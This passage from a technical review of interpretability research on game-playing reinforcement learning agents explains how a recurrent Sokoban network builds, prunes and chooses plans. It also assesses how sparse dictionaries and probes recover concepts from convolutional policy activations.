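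The same improvement appears in ordinary levels. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan at each tick. The macro F1 score, which averages F1 over the five classes, rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers for both agent movement and box pushes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also measured plan length by adding up the unbroken chains of predicted pushes that start at boxes. Length and F1 both grew over thinking steps and across the three ticks within a step. F1 reached about 84%, compared with about 60% for a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick per step.

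F1 measures agreement between the decoded plan and what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the agent settled on a bad plan and followed it. The corridor levels and the solve rate, which increased by 4.7% with six thinking steps, show that the plan itself can improve. In levels that the agent solved only with those six steps, its attempts without them put the first box on a target about four steps too early. However, the solve rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the agent solved one level with up to 16 steps but not with 32 or more.

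### One probe for every tick, or a new one at each?

Bush and colleagues trained their probes on cell states after the third tick of ordinary steps, then applied the same probes at every tick. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* likewise used a single box probe throughout. Let F(s, t) be the F1 score of a probe trained at tick s and tested at tick t. Applying the tick-3 probe at every tick measures F(3, t), while retraining at each tick would measure F(t, t).

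F(3, t) may rise because the plan is getting better, or because the network is moving a plan it already has into the directions that the probe learned to read. A rise in F(t, t) would show that more of the plan becomes linearly decodable, but each new probe could be using a different direction. Showing that the code is stable therefore requires both measurements. If F(3, t) is about as high as F(t, t) at every tick, the original directions work about as well as any others, and a low score early on means that the plan is incomplete.

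Neither paper reports this comparison, but other evidence limits how much the code could be drifting. The plan improves across thinking steps as well as within them. Across steps, you can compare third ticks with each other, where the network is at the same stage of its computation, so differences between ticks can't fully explain the improvement. Without using a probe, Taufeeque and colleagues also saw paths grow in the same channels over successive ticks.

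But some directions change meaning between ticks. In this network, channel 27 of the last layer marks the agent's square at the first tick and encodes the next action "left" across the whole board at the third. A fixed probe using this channel would confuse the two. The path channels seem to keep their meaning better than the channels that turn the plan into an action.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* excluded the first five steps of each episode from the box probe's training data, because the plan was still forming then. The probe's low accuracy at the start of an episode may therefore come partly from activations unlike those it was trained on. Bush and colleagues describe no such exclusion, which makes their curves easier to interpret.

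The earlier paper also probed a ResNet, a feedforward convolutional network that has no memory and computes its plan afresh for each observation. Its plan didn't improve over successive moves, so the gains in the DRC are unlikely to come merely from later boards being easier to predict. For the ResNet, the researchers did train a new probe for each layer. F1 rose over the early layers, up to 63.9%, while one probe that read all the layers together reached 84.5%. Different layers therefore seem to hold different parts of the plan, and since each layer has its own weights, there is little reason to expect them to encode the plan in the same way.

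### How a path starts and grows

Probes can detect that a path grew, and Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the weights that make it grow. The first segments come from the encoder kernels, which respond to the colours of the board. These kernels activate squares along a channel's direction around a box or the agent, and in the opposite direction around a target, since a box must arrive from there. For pushes to the right, one segment starts at the box and runs right, and another starts beside the target and runs left.

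Other kernels lengthen these segments. A push to the right from column 3 puts the box in column 4, so a planned push at column 3 should lead to another at column 4. A kernel in the box-right channel with a positive weight at offset i = −1 extends the path this way, because each square receives the value of the square to its left. A positive weight at i = +1 extends the path back from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call these *plan extension kernels*. Similar kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

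The extension kernels would extend a path past its destination if nothing opposed them. In one example, activation in the box-right channel spread onto the squares of the box and the target, and negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets cancelled the excess. The encoder similarly removes moves that the agent has already made. When a new observation shows the agent or a box on the next square, the encoder adds a value there with the opposite sign to the plan.

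Having several channels for one direction also speeds up planning, because a path can advance in one layer and then again in the next.

### Dead ends and competing routes

The network gives a negative value to a planned push that would run into a wall. The extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones, so this value travels back along the path and weakens it.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20×20 level. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because straight extension is stronger than turning. It turned at one wall and then hit another. Negative values spread from the second wall towards the junction, and the upward branch weakened. A different branch grew until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the second wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that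 ran through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues then repeated the intervention on 512 levels, choosing cases in which a planned move lost more than half its activation just after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, but in only 48.9% for those that represent imminent moves. Negative values at obstacles therefore cause much of the pruning of distant plans. They suggest that competition between routes partly explains the lower rate for imminent moves.

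This competition happens wherever two directions are active on one square. Each short-term channel supports its own direction there and inhibits the others. A simplified version with invented weights shows how quickly a small difference can decide the outcome. Let d and r be the activations for pushing a box down and right:

d′ = 1.5d − 0.5r

r′ = 1.5r − 0.5d

Values can't go below 0 or above 1. If d = 0.55 and r = 0.45, the next values are 0.60 and 0.40, then 0.70 and 0.30, then 0.90 and 0.10, and finally 1 and 0. The difference between the two directions' values doubles at each update until the limits cap it at 1.

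The real network made a similar choice in a level where a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. At the second tick of the first step, both routes were visible, and the box's square had similar activations for down and right. Both routes continued to grow from their two ends. By the last tick of the second step, the down activation dominated on the box's square, because the down channels' weights onto themselves are slightly larger than the right channels'. The extension kernels then strengthened the rest of the down-first route. In a test with two equally good routes, setting the kernels between the down and right channels to zero left both routes active, which confirms that the network chooses between routes through these connections.

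The agent sometimes starts moving before its choice of path is final. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes a level with two equally good paths, where the agent took three steps right, returned to the start and then went left.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the full pattern of inhibition early in training, after 19 million of 2 billion steps, though the weights kept growing. In the same network, most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. This timing fits the idea that competition helps the agent use extra computation, but many other parts of the network were also changing then.

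### Two pushes from the same square

Competition between directions causes a problem when both are correct at different times. Suppose one box must go right from a square now, and another must go down from the same square twenty moves later. If all planned moves competed, the plan for the first push would erase the plan for the second.

The network avoids this by representing distant moves in separate channels. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are *long-term* and mainly represent moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The others are *short-term* and cover roughly the next ten steps. Only short-term channels inhibit one another, so a long-term channel can hold the downward push while a short-term channel holds the push to the right.

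Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a downward push, planned to follow a push to the right, moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one. Before the first push, the long-term channel already sends a positive signal to the short-term down channel, but the short-term right channel sends a strong negative signal to that channel's input gate, which keeps new content out. After the agent pushes right, this inhibition disappears and the downward push enters the short-term channel. On average, the long-term signal fades after the first move for down, left and right, but not for up.

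A concept such as "a box will go down from here" can therefore have one direction when the move is near and another when it is distant. A probe that reads only the short-term direction will miss the later push until the first one is over. The box probe of Bush and colleagues is also limited because its label is the *next* push from each square. For this square, the correct output would be "right", which leaves out the second push. A separate probe, trained on pushes more than ten steps ahead, could be used to look for that second push.

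The number of long-term channels varies somewhat between training runs. The automatic labelling found five in the original network and between two and five in each of four others, compared with 26 to 33 short-term channels.

### Walking in circles to gain time

During normal play, the agent isn't given thinking steps, but it often creates its own by walking around without touching a box and returning to where it started, losing 0.1 reward per step. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* calls this *pacing* and reports 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps of an episode.

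The plan improves faster during these cycles. On hard levels, the F1 score of the box probe rose by 0.96 percentage points per step in cycles and by 0.60 outside them, and the plan gained 2.03 squares per step in cycles and 1.37 outside them. On medium levels, the F1 score rose by 1.40 points per step in cycles and by 0.84 outside them. The researchers compared steps at the same time in an episode, since plans change most near the start, but didn't match them by plan quality. Cycles began with an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% for the comparison steps, so the plan may have improved faster in cycles partly because it had more room to improve.

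Interventions provide better evidence. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 steps afterwards in at least 60% of levels. They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the agents stood still more, while the total time spent in cycles, including standing still, stayed about the same. Most of the agent's pacing evidently gives it time to compute, though some cycles may be accidental.

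A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, so pacing may not depend on any linear "keep thinking" signal. The agent may instead pace when no part of the plan is yet strong enough to determine a useful move, although nobody has tested this explanation.

### Longer boards and stronger kernels

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tested the network on zig-zag levels, where boxes must travel through a series of long lanes. With a simple readout that works on boards of any size, the network solved every such level up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had.

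Taufeeque and colleagues found that path activations fade with distance. In a large level that the network couldn't solve, the plan didn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each extension multiplies an activation by 0.8, a path that starts at 1 has a strength of 0.11 after 10 squares and 0.001 after 30. More ticks don't help, because they repeat the same multiplication and the distant squares settle at these low values. Multiplying all the extension weights by 1.2 would raise the factor to 0.96 and the strength after 30 squares to 0.29.

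They tried this remedy by scaling up the kernels through which hidden states update the memory. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the dead-end level, which the original network could solve only at 20×20. The main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop, unable to abandon a wrong path, while activations elsewhere change erratically. In the simplified calculation, scaling by 1.4 raises the signal's multiplier to 1.12, so signals grow with distance instead of fading, and a wrong path could become too strong to prune.

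The experiment supports the account of how plans grow, because changing the weights had roughly the effect the account predicts. But it doesn't isolate the extension kernels. Scaling only the kernels of path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels between hidden states, so other channels must also help maintain long plans.

### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans by a form of search. Their definition of planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. In one example, the decoded plan sends two boxes to the same target. Over the next two ticks, the plan changes to send one box elsewhere, leaving the target to the box that can't reach any other. In other examples, paths grow from several boxes and targets at once, which they call parallelized bidirectional search. These examples come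 from handcrafted levels chosen to display each pattern, so we can't tell from them how often each one occurs.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reached the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. It defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The researchers found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and they couldn't find a value for each plan with their probes. The number of thinking steps a level needed also had little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. That last result is evidence only against search that resembles A*, because a network that extends many paths at once could solve some levels in few steps even when A* has to examine many positions.

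Later work by Taufeeque and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, studies the same network and explains part of what was missing. Two routes can be active at once, and the connections between channels select one. They argue that path activations resemble a value function, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the route with stronger activations. They also describe the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

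The paper's own experiment shows that these activations are a poor measure of predicted reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer plan should have a lower value. Two partial routes were placed in the network's memory, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the other had two, it chose the shorter one. The choice depended on which route connected with the target first and most strongly. In normal play, all routes start from nothing and shorter ones usually connect sooner, so the agent appears to prefer short routes without comparing their lengths.

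*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists, among findings about planning agents, that the agent revises a plan when its route is "infeasible or inferior". The evidence is stronger for infeasible routes. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to a new route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The inhibition that Taufeeque and colleagues found is a possible mechanism, since an established route would suppress any new one at the box's square.

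The DRC therefore does search, if search includes growing several partial routes, pruning those that fail and keeping the one that connects. The stricter definition requires comparing routes by the reward they would bring, which the DRC hasn't been shown to do. A strong path activation is therefore evidence that the network has selected a route, but not that it has rated that route above the alternatives.

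Taufeeque and colleagues give the most detailed account, but the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and they don't know what makes it switch. Their analysis covers only DRCs trained on Sokoban. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a minimal recurrent network that could serve as a simpler test case. If paths also grew and competed in such a network, the mechanism would be less likely to depend on the DRC's particular gates.

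## Sparse dictionaries for convolutional policy activations

Dictionary methods search a large set of recorded activation vectors for a collection of directions that can rebuild every vector, using only a few directions at a time. The researcher then looks at when each direction is active and tries to name it. These methods can find concepts that nobody has labelled, which a probe cannot, as well as concepts spread across several channels, which a researcher would miss by inspecting channels one at a time.

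### More directions than channels

These methods are most useful when a network stores concepts in superposition. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) defines superposition as representing more features than neurons by assigning the features to an overcomplete set of directions. An overcomplete set has more directions than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal.

Suppose a layer has two channels and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

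d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0), and their projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero gives the correct feature values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the projections onto their directions are both 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the activations cancel to (0, 0), so the arrangement works only when the features are rarely active together. Neither channel can be interpreted by itself, because the first responds to all three features and the second rises for one and falls for another.

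Game boards suit superposition because a square seldom holds more than one object, but that doesn't make superposition necessary. The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has three to six channels for each direction in which a box can be pushed, which doesn't suggest a shortage of channels.

### Rebuilding a vector from a few entries

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to reproduce its input. For an activation vector a, it computes

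z = max(0, W_e a + b_e)

â = W_d z + b_d

The code z usually has more entries than a. Column i of W_d is the dictionary entry d_i, a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction â is the offset b_d plus the sum of all z_i d_i. Training minimizes the average of

|a − â|² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the z_i to zero.

The penalty makes an SAE underestimate a feature even when it has found the right direction. If the input is s times a single dictionary entry of length one, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With s = 3 and λ = 1, the SAE gives 2.5 instead of 3. An SAE can also halve z_i and double the length of d_i, which halves its penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) prevents this by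 multiplying each |z_i| by the length of d_i.

A top-k SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Applied to each square of a feature map, it gives an empty floor square as many nonzero entries as a square with a box and several planned moves.

Non-negative matrix factorization is an older relative of the SAE. The researcher stacks N activation vectors, all with non-negative values, as the rows of a matrix A and looks for two smaller non-negative matrices with

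A ≈ Z D

The rows of D are the directions, and Z gives their strengths in each sample. Researchers usually choose fewer directions than channels. A small set of directions is easy to inspect, but it can't separate a larger number of features in superposition.

### Three ways to cut up a map

In a language model, each token supplies one vector to the SAE. A convolutional layer outputs a tensor of C channels on an H×W grid, so the researcher has to decide what counts as a sample.

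The simplest choice is to share one dictionary across all positions. The C channel values at each position form one sample, each dictionary entry is a direction in channel space, and an entry's activations across positions form a map. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this approach to an image model, with 768 values per image patch and 8,192 dictionary entries.

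Alternatively, the researcher can flatten the tensor and treat the whole map as one sample. Each dictionary entry is then a direction over the whole map, with one activation per board.

In a convolutional dictionary, an entry D_i is a small patch of channel vectors that can appear anywhere on the map:

â(x, y) = b + Σ_i Σ_u Σ_v z_i(x − u, y − v) D_i(u, v)

A single activation z_i adds the whole patch around its position. In the maze agent, the cheese produces a patch of activity several positions wide, which a single dictionary entry could represent.

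For a layer with 32 channels on a 10×10 board and a dictionary of 512 entries, the sizes are as follows, excluding offsets.

| Dictionary | Meaning of an entry | Numbers per entry | Samples per board | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all squares | A mixture of channels at any square | 32 | 100 | 32,768 |
| Convolutional, 3×3 | A local pattern anywhere on the board | 288 | 100, overlapping | 294,912 |
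| Flattened map | A pattern over the whole board | 3,200 | 1 | 3,276,800 |

The table makes the flattened dictionary look better than it is. Flattening the map turns the same object on two squares into two unrelated vectors, so the dictionary may need a separate entry for each location. To match 512 entries shared across 100 squares, it would need 51,200 entries and about 328 million weights, with only one sample per board to train them. Its advantage is that one entry can represent a quantity that describes the whole board.

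A shared dictionary is poorly suited to anything that spans several squares. If different mixtures of channels represent the centre and the edge of a cheese patch, the dictionary will have separate entries for them, and neither will represent cheese in general. The DRC's shifted channels add to the problem because the vector at one square combines information about several neighbouring squares.

A convolutional dictionary can represent such a pattern with one entry, but it can also contain several shifted copies of it. A pattern that covers two squares side by side fits into a 3×3 patch in six positions. Six entries could therefore represent the same pattern, each with its activation map shifted to compensate, and the loss does not prevent this. Training an ordinary SAE on cropped 3×3 patches makes the problem worse, because the pattern appears in all six positions across the crops.

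High average explained variance doesn't guarantee that any of the three dictionaries represents the objects, because most squares are background. On the 10×10 Sokoban boards, the 36 squares around the edge are always walls, while the agent, four boxes and four targets occupy at most nine squares. If every square contributed equally to the variance, a dictionary could fail completely on those nine squares and still explain 91% of it. Squares with objects probably vary more than walls do, so such a failure would probably reduce the explained variance by more than nine percentage points.

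*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) deals with a similar imbalance in a robot policy whose vectors represent image patches, words and the coming action. Since most of the vectors represent image patches, the dictionary has several times more entries than the vectors have dimensions, which leaves some entries for words and actions. A larger dictionary has room for rare concepts but doesn't give them more weight in the loss. Oversampling squares with objects would give them more weight, and reporting the error separately for each kind of square would show whether this worked.

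### Finding objects in a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers used matrix factorization to study an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The network had five convolutional layers and no memory, and trained for about 2 billion steps. The researchers focused on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because they found the other layers much harder to interpret. Their factorization treated each position in each observation as a sample, so it produced channel directions shared by all positions.

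They got better results from factorizing *attributions* than from factorizing activations. An attribution estimates how much each activation contributes to a network's output, in this case to the value. If V(A) is the value that the later layers compute from the tensor A, the attribution is

A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇V(αA) dα

The entries of this tensor add up to V(A) − V(0). Some are negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts into separate samples. Attributions reduce the background problem, because an activation that hardly affects the value has an attribution near zero no matter how much it varies. In one published example, ten of the many thousands of activations accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution.

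With four directions, the method separated buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixed group of agents and enemies moving right. The directions were mostly close to single channels, whether the researchers factorized activations or attributions, so the factorization had in effect selected the important channels.

To test whether the network uses a direction v, they removed it from the input to the next layer. They multiplied the channel weights at each offset of that layer's kernels by

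P = I − v vᵀ / |v|²

which deletes the component along v at every position and leaves the rest unchanged. The original agent failed 0.37% of levels because of buzzsaws. After the researchers removed the buzzsaw direction, it failed 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies didn't increase. Removing the direction for enemies moving left raised failures from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, although enemies can turn around, so the two categories aren't fully separate. Each figure comes from 10,000 levels.

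These edits are good evidence that the network uses the directions. However, when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.2% of levels due to buzzsaws, so removing the direction had only about 40% of the effect of hiding them. As the researchers concluded, the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The direction for coins also responded to a marker in the top left corner of the image, where the game paints the agent's speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so later layers that distinguish positions, such as the fully connected ones, could tell the two apart. A dictionary shared by all positions can't separate them if they produce the same mixture of channels. A flattened dictionary could, but it would need many more entries.

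A dictionary can also fail because the agent has learned nothing general enough for people to interpret. The researchers varied the number of training levels and trained two agents at each setting. Two people then judged how many of eight features in each agent were interpretable. In agents trained on 100 levels, which completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels, they judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable. In agents trained on 100,000 levels, which completed more than 99% of new levels, the average was 84%. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could partly guess which kind of agent they were looking at.

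### After the flattened layer

An SAE can avoid the question of positions if it reads a layer after the flattening. DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, did this with a deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pacman. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. This one has three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and the SAE reads the 512 units just before the output. The SAE has 2,048 entries and allows 50 to be active at a time.

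Each entry's effect on the action values is also known exactly. The output is a linear function of this layer, so an active entry adds z_i W_out d_i to the action values, where W_out holds the output weights. Entry 55, for example, was active in 1.05% of frames, consistently when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it favoured going up or continuing left. This concept includes a location, as expected in a layer that no longer has a spatial map.

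Entry 1410 was active when the player was losing its last life, at which point no action can change the score. Recognizing that no reward is left should improve a Q-network's estimates of future reward, though DuPlessie argues that learning this concept brought the network no benefit. DuPlessie also infers that the network stores the concept in superposition from the fact that an SAE found it, but this doesn't follow, because one of the 512 units might represent it equally well and the paper doesn't compare the entry with single units.

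Many entries in these SAEs are dead, meaning they never activate, which casts doubt on how well the SAEs fit the networks. About 80% of the entries appeared dead over 1,000 games. DuPlessie's follow-up, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, covered 24 networks and found that 70 to 85% of the entries in each SAE were dead. For 17 of the 24 networks, the SAE had fewer live entries than the layer had units (512).

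If the networks relied heavily on superposition, a good SAE should find more features than units. The low counts could mean that these networks don't need that many features. DuPlessie considers this possible, partly because the networks that played best tended to have a moderate number of live entries, while those with very few or very many played worse. However, a curve fitted to this pattern explained only a third of the variation in scores.

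The low counts could also mean that the SAEs trained badly. One live entry responded both when the player was heading for a power-up and when it could catch a ghost. These situations are unrelated, and the SAE could have used a separate entry for each, since well over a thousand were idle. But in a plain top-k SAE, an entry whose activation never ranks among the k largest receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can stay dead even if it would be useful.

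An SAE trained only for reconstruction may also devote its entries to activity that has little to do with behaviour. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this by adding a third term to the loss, which measures how well a linear function of the code predicts the policy's action scores:

|a − â|² + β Σ_i |z_i| + α |G(z) − ℓ|²

Here ℓ holds the policy's action scores, G is the linear function and α is 0.1. The dictionary takes single vectors from a policy that makes decisions token by token, but the same term could be used on a convolutional activation map. However, the code's success at predicting actions is no longer much evidence about the policy, because the SAE was trained to make the code predict them. Only an intervention could then show that the policy uses a dictionary entry.

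### Comparing good and bad plans in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with a search over possible moves. The Leela network that Poupart studied is a convolutional residual network with an added mechanism that rescales whole channels. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats each square as a sample, and its dictionary has 2,048 entries for 256-dimensional activations.

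Poupart wanted features related to plans, so each training example combined two board positions. One was the current position and the other came from a later point in a line of play, either the line the program preferred or a worse one. The dictionary has two parts, and an extra loss term separates them:

Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ |d⁺ d⁻|

The codes c⁺ and c⁻ are the common features for the preferred and the worse line, and d⁺ and d⁻ are the distinguishing features. The first sum is zero if the common features are the same in both lines, and the second is zero if no distinguishing feature is active in both. For example, a distinguishing feature with values of 3 and 0 adds nothing to the second sum, while one with values of 3 and 1 adds 3.

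The separation had little success. A linear probe predicting whether a position came from the preferred line reached an F1 of 0.566 with the distinguishing features and 0.537 with the common ones. Random guessing would score about 0.50 if the two kinds of line were equally frequent. Poupart writes that the common features did better, but the published table shows the opposite.

The reconstruction was also weaker than in the other studies, explaining 81% of the variance with about 73 active entries per sample. Poupart describes one feature that seems to mark protected pieces or safe squares and another that seems to mark threats by rooks. Poupart picked both by hand and did not test whether the network uses them.

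Many features depended heavily on location. One was active mainly on a1, a corner of the board. Poupart used entropy to measure how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the 64 squares. The average for the distinguishing features was 2.33, equivalent to an even spread over about ten squares if the logarithms are natural, or five if they are in base two. Some of this concentration comes from chess itself, since castled kings, for example, usually stand on a few squares. But padding can also give the vector at a square information about its position, so even a dictionary shared across squares can learn entries for particular ones.

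Other features were active on almost every square in one line of play and on no squares in another. Poupart compares them to look-up tables. These features suggest that the dictionary memorized part of its training data, which came from 200,000 starting positions.

### Dictionary entries against single channels

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* directly compared an SAE with single channels in the DRC. The researchers trained a separate top-k SAE on each layer's hidden state, using the 32 numbers at one square as a sample. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 2,048 entries with 4 to 16 active at a time, and kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had interpretable features. For the last layer, they chose an SAE with eight active entries.

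Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The channel's score for moving down is calculated from its precision (98.4%), the share of its detections that are right, and its recall (80.8%), the share of actual cases it detects.

| Concept | Single channel | SAE entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target squares | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Boxes and targets not yet solved | 92.8 | 90.7 |
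| Solved targets | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 |

The channels were ahead by 5.9 points, averaged over the four moves. For the left move, the SAE entry was more precise than the channel (96.1% against 85.5%) but detected far fewer cases (63.2% against 84.6%). The limit of eight active entries may explain the missed cases, because an entry that ranks ninth at a square counts as absent. Other entries might also cover some of them. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the SAE found worse directions.

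The SAE also uses two entries for what the network represents with one channel. Channel 7 of the last layer is positive for unsolved boxes and targets and negative for solved ones, but an SAE's code can't be negative, so each meaning gets its own entry. The number of live entries can therefore overstate the number of directions a network uses.

The limited evidence so far suggests that dictionaries add little to channels that are already readable. In both CoinRun and Sokoban, the directions that people could interpret were close to single channels or already available in them. The Sokoban comparison is more direct, but it covers only one network with 32 channels per layer, whose gates favour storing concepts in single channels. The seven example features listed for the last layer don't include a planned push, although Taufeeque and colleagues later found many channels for pushes in the same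 network. People chose the features by inspection, so they could have missed an unfamiliar concept spread over several channels.

It is also unclear how much the explained variance means, because the vectors are so short. Rebuilding 32 numbers from eight dictionary entries isn't very hard, and keeping the eight largest channels at each square might do nearly as well. If it did, the dictionary would have captured no structure beyond the individual channels.

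A stricter test puts the reconstruction back into the network and measures performance. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* did this for a transformer that predicts legal moves on a 6×6 Othello board. Accuracy was between 99.3 and 99.6% with the dictionaries in place, compared with 99.62% for the original model. The dictionaries were trained to preserve the model's predictions, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve than training them to reconstruct activations. In a DRC, errors would feed back into the memory at every tick, so a dictionary that misses 10% of the variance could spoil a plan within a few moves.

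The 21 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label are a good place to look for evidence that a dictionary can improve on single channels in this agent, because they probably carry some of the plan. If an SAE entry combined several of these channels into a recognizable concept, and editing it changed the agent's route, the SAE would have revealed something that inspecting single channels had missed.

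## Time, score, game phase and other quantities with no location

Unlike a box or a planned push, the number of moves left in an episode has no location on the board. The same is true of the score, the phase of a chess game and the agent's estimate of its future reward. A convolutional agent can store such a quantity only in its feature maps, so it must represent one number with the activations of many squares. There are several ways to do this, and each needs a different probe and a different edit.

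### Four ways to store one number

The simplest way to encode such a quantity is a *plane*, a channel that has the same value at every square. A 1×1 probe can read the quantity at any square, and a later kernel can combine it with whatever is on that square. An edit has to change the whole plane. Changing one square of a 10×10 board moves the plane's average by only a hundredth of the edit, but a kernel that reads that square receives the full change.

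A network can also represent a quantity as the *sum* of a map that marks objects or events. A probe on the map's average over the board can recover the total, but a probe on one square can detect only whether that square contributes. To change the total, the researcher activates or silences individual squares. Adding a small constant everywhere would change the sum just as much, but it would weakly activate every square at once, which never happens in play.

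An agent can instead store the number on a single square where nothing else happens, such as a wall square at the edge. To do this, it needs positional information, which zero padding or a boundary map can supply. A whole-map probe can give that square its own weight, but averaging over the board mixes its value with those of the other 99 squares.

Finally, the quantity may become linear only after flattening, in the hidden units of a fully connected layer. In that case, no linear probe on the map can decode it, however large the probe is.

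| Code | Probe that finds it | Edit that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1×1 probe at any square | The whole channel |
| Sum | Probe on the board average | Adding or removing active squares |
| Parked value | Whole-map probe, or a separate probe for that square | One activation |
| After flattening | Probe on the hidden units | The hidden units |

### Boxes left to place

In Sokoban, let m(x, y) be 1 on the square of every box that isn't yet on a target, and 0 elsewhere. The number of boxes left to place is

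N = Σ_x Σ_y m(x, y)

This is a whole-map direction with a weight of 1 at every square, so the count is linear. "Exactly one box is left" is not. Suppose a linear classifier has weights u₁ and u₂ on two squares and an offset b. Depending on where the unplaced boxes are, it must satisfy

(square 1 only): u₁ + b > 0

(square 2 only): u₂ + b > 0

(neither): b ≤ 0

(both): u₁ + u₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first two lines gives u₁ + u₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives the opposite. A fully connected layer can solve the problem with two rectified units that have different thresholds, r₁ = max(0, N) and r₂ = max(0, N − 1). For N = 0 to 4, r₁ − 2r₂ is 0, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so it exceeds 0.5 only when one box is left.

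Whether a concept is linear can depend on which boards we include. An episode ends when the last box reaches its target, so N is never 0 on boards where the agent has to act. On those boards, "exactly one left" needs only one threshold, N < 1.5, which a linear probe can read, while "exactly two left" still needs two.

In the DRC, the sum of channel 7 of the last layer over the board could give the number of unsolved boxes. If the channel were exactly 1 on each unsolved box or target and −1 on each solved one, a four-box board with N boxes unsolved would sum to 2N − (4 − N) = 3N − 4, which is 8, 5, 2 and −1 as N falls from four to one. The real channel is noisier, and neither of the two Sokoban papers that describe it tests whether the agent uses this sum.

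Mean and max pooling extract different information from such a map. On a 10×10 board, the mean of m is N/100, which gives the number of unplaced boxes, N, while the maximum is 1 as long as any box is left. Unlike the mean of a constant plane, the mean of m also depends on the size of the board. Four unplaced boxes give a mean of 0.04 on a 10×10 board and 0.01 on a 20×20 board, so a network that computes counts from means could underestimate them on larger boards.

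### How the DRC sends its next move everywhere

The DRC has to turn a plan spread over the board into one move. No whole-map direction can extract that move from separate maps of the agent and the plan. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues study computes the move at the agent's square and then sends it to every other square.

Four *grid next-action* channels, one for each direction, detect the agent's next move. Their forget gates receive a positive contribution from the agent's square, and planned agent moves in one direction contribute negatively to the channels for the other three. By the second tick, the channel for the next move is strongly active at the agent's square. Max-pooling then spreads this activation across the whole *pooled next-action* channel for that direction by the third tick, when the flattened head reads the hidden state.

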